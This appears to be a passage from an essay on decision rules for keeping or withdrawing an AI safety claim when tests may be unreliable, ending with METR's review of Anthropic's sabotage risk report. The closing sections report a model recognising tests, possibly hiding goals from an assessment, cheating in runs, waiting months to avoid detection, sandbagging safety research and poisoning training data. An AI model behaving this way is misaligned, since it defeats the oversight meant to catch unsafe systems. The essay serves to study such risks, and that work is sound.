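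Jewson adds that a single power generally can't correct the uncertainty about every quantity in a model. This is serious in the running example, where an evaluator may want to discount the pass heavily and U hardly at all. Two powers would allow that, but most of these rules for choosing powers need many observations from the same source, and the evaluator has one pass and one study. In practice, someone would have to pick the powers by judgement, as they did the reliability prior.

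### Unknown dependence

The running example assumes that S and R are independent. If an evaluator knows only the probabilities of two claims, and nothing about how they are related, the Fréchet bounds limit the probability that both are true:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If P(S) = 0.7 and P(R) = 0.8, the probability that S and R are both true can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and it is 0.56 if they are independent. The consequences below assume that U still depends only on R.

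| P(S and R) at the start (invented figures) | P(S) after the pass | P(S) after the pass and U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the lowest possible | 1 | 1 |
| 0.56, independence | 0.927 | 0.831 |
| 0.602, the dependent case in the first section | 0.883 | 0.722 |
| 0.7, the highest possible | 0.795 | 0.493 |

In the top row, tests are always reliable for unsafe systems, so a pass proves the system is safe and U can't change that. In the bottom row, tests are unreliable only for unsafe systems, so evidence that the tests are unreliable is also evidence that the system is unsafe. Doubt about the independence assumption therefore matters more here than a 10% contamination of the reliability prior. The bounds need no extra parameter, but they are wide because they allow the most extreme dependence in both directions. An evaluator could narrow them with evidence about whether the models that are best at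 recognising tests are also the most likely to be unsafe.

### Confidence in a whole safety case

In a safety case, the same uncertainty about dependence arises wherever several claims support another. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. They used to recommend multiplying confidences or, more cautiously, adding up doubts, the two rules that Barrett and his co-authors applied. Adding up doubts gives the lower Fréchet bound on the probability that all the claims are true.

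Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules reduce confidence at every level of the argument, so the top claim always gets very low confidence, and both largely ignore how the argument works. A second line of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence, but multiplication lowers it.

In the new method, the rule for combining confidences depends on how the supporting claims relate to each other. If they address the same worry in independent ways, the assessor multiplies the *doubts*. Confidence of 95% from testing and 90% from an analysis of the program's code leaves a doubt of 5% × 10% = 0.5%. If the claims cover separate hazards, the assessor takes a weighted average. Multiplying the confidences is still right for a chain in which every step must succeed, such as detecting an attack,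 revising the safety case and taking the system offline in the AI example from Barrett and his co-authors.

The choice of rule has a large effect. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case in which three supporting claims have confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the three claims are related | Confidence in the claim they support |
|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | at least 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | 0.612 |
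| Equal, separate parts of the problem | 0.85 |
| Same worry, complete overlap | 0.9 |
| Same worry, independent | 0.997 |

If the assessor doesn't know how far two lines of evidence overlap, Fréchet bounds give the limits on their combined confidence. Two lines with 49% confidence each give 74% together if they are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives and investigating further if the difference matters.

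An evaluator should be careful about which numbers go into these rules. Suppose passes in two separate categories, both weakened by results like U, each give P(S) = 0.831 alone. Multiplying the doubts gives P(S) = 0.972, but Bayes' rule gives 0.912. Both figures of 0.831 already include the starting probability of 0.7, so multiplying the doubts counts that probability twice.

Bloomfield and Rushby also attach a "sideclaim" to each step of an argument, stating the conditions under which the step is sound. In the running example, R would be the sideclaim of the step from the pass to S. They multiply confidence in the step by confidence in its sideclaim, which is 0.438 after the pass and U. This is the probability that the argument works. The system may be safe even if the argument fails, so to get the probability that it is safe, they suggest a formula like the one Ord and his co-authors used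 for flawed arguments. Here it gives 0.438 × 1 + 0.562 × 0.7, which is again 0.831.

### Graydon and Holloway's critique

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway at NASA made the main challenge to all such figures. In a 2016 report and a 2017 paper, they examined 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument and changed the published examples until the methods gave implausible answers. Bloomfield and Rushby recount several of these cases.

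Some methods give high overall confidence even when one supporting claim is weak. If nineteen of twenty claims have high confidence and the other has very little, their average stays high. Averages can also depend on how the writer divides up the argument. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. In another method, confidence that the list of hazards was complete could drop from 99.9% to 0.01% while confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90% to 86%.

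Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with objections to it. A claim with very low confidence would fail that review, so nobody would average it with the others. They consider the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole campaign. Because they also multiply by confidence in the sideclaim, their figure in the hazard example would drop from 89.9% to 0.009%.

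The last reply is convincing. The reply about weak claims works for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. Suppose reviewers accept twenty claims, nineteen with 99% confidence and one with 60% (invented figures). The average is 97%, which hides the weak claim. The old product rule gives 50% and the old sum-of-doubts rule gives 41%, either of which would alert a reader. Bloomfield and Rushby keep these two rules as supplementary checks for this purpose.

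Graydon and Holloway also worried that using numbers implies more precision than anyone has. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger and cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on risk calculations although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. But they add that words can mislead too, as when people read different meanings into "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion. For behavioural tests of alignment, the harder part of the critique concerns the review before any calculation, in which reviewers must accept or reject the sideclaim that the tests are reliable. After a result like U, with P(R) at 0.438, they could not reasonably do either.

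## What the methods advise about a standing safety claim

When a system is already in use, its safety claim is a standing claim, one that people already rely on, so doing nothing after U keeps it in place. Reviewers can leave a question about the tests open, but the developer still has to decide whether to go on using the system. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for turning a probability, or a range of probabilities, into a decision. As before, all figures for the running example are invented.

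### Rules for deciding with a range

With a single probability, the decision depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Wrongful withdrawal means giving up a safe system, and wrongful retention means continuing to rely on an unsafe one. If wrongful retention is *k* times as costly, keeping the claim has the better expected result when P(S) is above

*k* / (1 + *k*)

A threshold of 0.75 implies that wrongly keeping the claim is three times as bad as wrongly withdrawing it, and a threshold of 0.85 implies that it is nearly six times as bad.

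Suppose keeping the claim is worth 1 if the system is safe and −3 if it is unsafe, while withdrawing it is worth 0 either way. The expected value of keeping it is 4 × P(S) − 3. For the precise evaluator, whose P(S) is 0.831 after the pass and U, it is about 0.32. Across the credal set, P(S) ranges from 0.722 to 0.964, so the expected value ranges from −0.11 to 0.86. Keeping the claim is therefore the better choice under some members of the set, but not under others.

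Maximin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, scores each option by the lowest expected value any member gives it. Withdrawing the claim scores 0 and keeping it scores −0.11, so the rule recommends withdrawal. When withdrawing has a fixed value, as it does here, keeping the claim scores higher exactly when the lower probability of S is above the threshold. The lower-bound rule is therefore a special case of maximin, except when the two options tie.

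Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one member. Walley's rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option does better under every member. Bradley and Steele recommended this permissive rule for decisions about free evidence. Troffaes (2007) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that E-admissibility and maximality agree when there are only two options. In the example, both rules let the evaluator either keep the claim or withdraw it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Levi used E-admissibility as a first filter and then applied other considerations, such as how secure each option is.

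The economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected values. With equal weights, keeping the claim scores 0.37, so the evaluator keeps it. The evaluator would withdraw it only if they put more than 88% of the weight on the lowest value. The choice of weight reflects an attitude to uncertainty, so no study of the tests could show that the weight was wrong.

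The permissive rules at least reflect how much the evaluator knows. Troffaes observes that they permit fewer options as the credal set shrinks, whereas maximin usually picks a single option even when the evaluator knows nothing.

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies two thresholds to the results from earlier sections. "Either" means the rule permits keeping or withdrawing the claim. Given the same bounds, conservative Bayesian inference gives the same results as the lower-bound rule in the second row.

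| Method (invented figures) | P(S) before U | P(S) after U | Verdict after U at 0.75 | Verdict after U at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise updating | 0.927 | 0.831 | Keep | Withdraw |
| Credal set, lower-bound rule | 0.831 | 0.722 | Withdraw | Never accepted |
| Credal set, E-admissibility or maximality | 0.831 to 0.981 | 0.722 to 0.964 | Either | Either |
| Credal set, Hurwicz rule with equal weights | 0.906 | 0.843 | Keep | Withdraw |
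| 10% contamination of the reliability prior, lower-bound rule | 0.900 | 0.800 | Keep | Withdraw |
| Tempering with a power of 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.879 | Keep | Keep |
| Three-entry model that allows for gamed tests | 0.893 | 0.670 | Withdraw | Withdraw |

At a threshold of 0.75, the lower-bound rule withdraws a claim that precise updating keeps. At 0.85, precise updating withdraws the claim, but U changes nothing under the lower-bound rule, which had never accepted it. Someone who judged caution by how often a method withdrew claims would therefore rank the lower-bound rule as more cautious at 0.75 and precise updating as more cautious at 0.85.

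Apart from the permissive rules, every method in the table keeps the claim at thresholds below 0.670 and none keeps it above 0.879, so the choice among these methods matters only between those thresholds. Many safety cases concern harms so severe that the threshold would be far higher. At a threshold of 0.99, every method would have rejected the claim even before the study, because the highest probability for the claim in the credal set after the pass was only 0.981.

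The two lower-bound rows differ because one set is wider than the other. The contamination class allows only small departures from a reliability prior of 0.8 and fixes the likelihood ratio of U at 4, and it gives the same verdicts as precise updating. The wider set would also keep the claim at 0.75 if the evaluator raised the lowest reliability prior from 0.5 to 0.72 or cut the highest ratio from 10 to 3.8. Research is more likely to settle the value of the ratio than that of the prior.

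Changing the credal set's width would not reproduce the three-entry model's 0.670, because that model includes the possibility that the tests are gamed, which the credal set leaves out. At a threshold of 0.75, a prior probability of gaming above about 3% is enough to change the verdict, and the evaluator should then withdraw the claim.

Tempering is the only method that keeps the claim at both thresholds, but this is mostly due to the assumption that reliable tests never pass an unsafe system. In the variation where reliable tests pass 5% of unsafe systems, tempering gives the same verdicts as precise updating.

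### What each mistake costs

So far, withdrawing the claim has been worth 0 whether or not the system is safe. One could instead score only the two mistakes, with a loss of 1 for withdrawing the claim when the system is safe and a loss of 3 for keeping it when the system is unsafe. This doesn't change a precise evaluator's choice, because it lowers the value of both options by 1 if the system is safe, so the difference between them stays the same. E-admissibility and maximality also give the same answers.

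Maximin, however, now recommends keeping the claim, with the same probabilities and the same threshold of 0.75. Across the credal set, the expected loss from keeping the claim is at most 0.84, while the expected loss from withdrawing it can reach 0.96. The lower-bound rule guards specifically against wrongly keeping a claim, so an evaluator who worried equally about the worst case for both mistakes would not follow it here.

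This one-sided caution is often reasonable because a developer can usually reinstate a claim after better tests, but may be unable to undo the harm from an unsafe system. However, withdrawal can also create risks. Anthropic reported using Claude Opus 4.6 in its own security work and safeguards, so suspending such a model could weaken protections that depend on it. Withdrawal also stops the collection of evidence from real use, which artificial tests do not provide.

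Developers often have a third option, such as restricting a system to low-risk tasks, and the decision rules for credal sets can then disagree. Schervish and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a sure payment of 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, and a bet that pays 1 if it does not. The probability of the event is between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximin selects the sure payment because it has the highest worst-case expected value. E-admissibility rules out the sure payment and permits either bet, because at every probability in the range one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5. Maximality permits all three options, because none has a higher expected value than another at every probability in the range.

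The same pattern appears in the running example if restricting the system leads to a loss of 0.8, from missed benefits and remaining harm, whether or not the system is safe.

| Option after U (invented figures) | Cost if safe | Cost if unsafe | Expected cost across the credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the claim | 0 | 3 | 0.11 to 0.84 |
| Withdraw the claim | 1 | 0 | 0.72 to 0.96 |
| Restrict the system | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

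Maximin selects the restriction, which many people would consider the sensible compromise. E-admissibility excludes it, because keeping the claim has the lowest expected loss under members with P(S) above 0.75, and withdrawing it has the lowest under members with P(S) below 0.75. Troffaes argues for excluding such options on the grounds that a random choice between the others can do better. If the evaluator kept the claim with probability 1/4 and withdrew it otherwise, the expected loss would be 0.75 under every member, compared with 0.8 for the restriction. But a regulator could hardly defend deciding by lottery whether people should rely on a system. Without the lottery, maximality seems the better of the two permissive rules, since it leaves the restriction available.

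### Passing up a sure gain

Elga objects that people with credal sets can make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than another series would. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a claim, H, one immediately after the other, and tells you about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. If you take both, you are certain to gain $5.

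With a precise probability, you will always want at least one of the bets, because A is favourable when P(H) is below 0.6 and B is favourable when it is above 0.4. But suppose your probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Each bet is then favourable on some of the probabilities in your credal set and unfavourable on others, so the permissive rules let you refuse A and then B. You would end up with nothing when you could have had a certain $5 by taking both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that such a person must have precise probabilities.

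Elga also argues against several possible repairs. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but it would be odd for evidence too thin to justify an exact probability to justify exact betting odds. You could let each choice narrow your beliefs, so that refusing A made you confident enough of H to accept B. But then putting on a raincoat could make you confident of rain. Or you could adopt a plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same gains and losses from B whether or not they were offered A, so the earlier refusal should make no difference.

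Bradley and Steele replied in 2014 that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong, and that a rule may legitimately permit someone to refuse both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they add that a person who can't rank two very different goods may also make a series of choices that turns out worse than another. If Elga's argument showed that probabilities must be precise, a similar argument would show that everyone must be able to rank all goods, which seems implausible.

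The comparison is a good reason not to treat Elga's argument as a refutation of credal sets, but it is less reassuring for an organisation that could foresee the loss. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that at least one imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga has given no good reason to insist on the stronger version.

*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) narrows the original claim, because maximin escapes the argument if you look ahead. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley, 2019) sets out the steps for someone who knows nothing about H and is offered two bets, A and then B. If you have accepted A, you would accept B too, because the two together give you a certain $5, while A alone might lose $10. If you have refused A, you would also refuse B, because B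 alone might lose $10. Looking ahead from the start, you are therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so you accept A. However, the same kind of reasoning can lead you to pay to avoid free evidence.

A safety organisation could fall into Elga's trap if separate offices made related decisions. Suppose one office uses the lower-bound rule to decide whether to keep the claim, which is worth 1 if the system is safe and −3 if it is not. Another office uses maximin to decide whether to buy insurance that costs 0.5 and pays 4 if the system proves unsafe. After U, the lowest expected value is −0.11 for keeping the claim and −0.36 for buying the insurance, so both offices decline. Keeping the claim and buying the insurance would together have gained 0.5 whether or not the system was safe.

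Deciding both questions together avoids the loss. The example also assumes that an insurance payment can make up for the harm, which is doubtful for the most serious risks. Sure gains of this kind are probably rarer in safety decisions than in betting.

Bradley examines three newer rules, by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, that prevent people from refusing both bets. Under Moss's rule, for example, you act on one member of your credal set and seldom switch to another. But acting this consistently also rules out the common preferences about Ellsberg's urn, which no single member supports. Those preferences are one of the main reasons for using credal sets, so a rule that forbids them loses much of the sets' appeal.

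### Paralysis and convenient bounds

The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that credal sets lead to paralysis because they make so many options impossible to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credal sets are meant, in part, to represent such cases. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends indeterminate beliefs but accepts that they might leave us with no reason to call most interventions good, bad or neutral for the far future.

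In the running example, the permissive rules allow either decision whenever wrongful retention is between about 2.6 and 27 times as bad as wrongful withdrawal. A small extra benefit from the system would still leave both decisions permitted, although it would decide between two options of exactly equal value.

This gap is more serious for a standing claim, because keeping the claim requires no action. If a rule permits both options, a developer can do nothing and say that it complied. An organisation that adopts a permissive rule therefore needs a default for undecided cases, such as the lower-bound rule. A regulator could choose a different default, such as requiring the developer to restrict the system until new evidence moves the whole range to one side of the threshold.

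Self-serving bounds can also change the verdict. The ones considered earlier raised the lower probability of S to 0.780, so the lower-bound rule would keep the claim at a threshold of 0.75.

Precise updating is no less sensitive to the evaluator's choice of inputs. At a threshold of 0.85, an evaluator who started with a reliability prior of 0.80 would withdraw the claim after U, but one who started with 0.84 would keep it. Few reviewers could say why 0.80 was the better figure. Reporting only the final P(S) makes this choice harder to see than reporting a range, because readers may not realise how close the decision was. With a range, they can at least ask why the evaluator excluded the priors and ratios outside it.

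People can abuse these choices even when they disclose them. A regulator could make that harder by fixing the bounds, the threshold and the default before researchers run a study, and by asking someone other than the developer to propose them. This would not help with an explanation that nobody had thought of, so the regulator would also need a way to add explanations later.

### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

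METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how experienced evaluators handle a standing claim when part of its evidence has weakened. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of the model taking actions that contributed significantly to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed that argument in March 2026, when the model had been in public use for weeks.

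METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the support for it, mainly the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and considered the results not very informative without further work on how often this happened and how it affected behaviour. METR also noted low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own tests, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

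METR agreed with three of Anthropic's four supporting claims: that training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistently pursued goals, that the assessment had found no evidence of them, and that the model had limited ability to carry out complex plans undetected. It marked as "Uncertain" the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Anthropic also considered eight routes to catastrophe, and METR thought the arguments about three were weaker because they relied on the assessment: broad underperformance on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging decisions in major governments. It still mostly agreed that each contributed little risk.

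METR added that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion without the weeks of public deployment, which had passed without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. This deployment record is a different kind of evidence from the alignment tests.

Even weak evidence from a separate category can change a verdict. In the running example, the most sceptical member of the credal set has a P(S) of 0.722 after U. A deployment record would raise this to 0.75 if it were about 1.16 times as probable for a safe system as for an unsafe one. To raise it to 0.85, the record would have to be about 2.2 times as probable.

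Weeks without an incident may provide even less evidence about a model that waits before misbehaving. Anthropic acknowledged that a model could decide it must not get caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after release. The company considered this very unlikely without earlier warning signs. But a dangerous model that did this would be about as likely as a safe one to have a clean record.

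METR gave no probabilities and named no decision rule, so matching its reasoning to one of the methods requires interpretation. It treated the good test results as weak evidence and relied more on other things, unlike the three-entry evaluator, for whom such results become evidence against safety. It also accepted the conclusion while remaining uncertain about one of the supporting claims, so it did not apply the lower-bound rule to each claim separately. Anthropic had said that no single claim was sufficient to rule out dangerous goals, but METR evidently did not think the conclusion needed full confidence in each.

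METR's review is probably closest to using a credal set and checking whether the conclusion holds across all of it. METR called an issue "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion. It reserved "critical" for an issue severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion, and found none. In a credal set, this would mean that the probability that the model could have fooled the assessment varies between distributions, but the overall risk is low enough under all of them. When the same option is best under every distribution, E-admissibility, maximality, and maximin with a fixed value for withdrawal all recommend it, so we can't tell from the review which rule METR would follow if the best option varied between distributions.

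Precise updating with several categories of evidence fits nearly as well. In the first section's example, a second pass from a separate category kept P(S) at 0.964 even after U. An evaluator who reasoned this way would also lose some confidence but keep the claim. The credal reading has a slight advantage because METR's grades for issues depend on whether the conclusion still holds despite them, and because "Uncertain" leaves open a question that a single probability would have settled.

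The review is also a limited guide to decisions made before release, because METR drew on weeks of experience with a model Anthropic had already released. An evaluator deciding on release day would have had experience with earlier models and from pilot use, but no public deployment record for Opus 4.6 itself.

METR does not always find enough other support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic argument, that models no more capable than Opus 4.6 posed very low catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion, which leaves open whether the risk is very low. Anyone deciding whether to keep relying on the claim would still have needed a threshold and a default.
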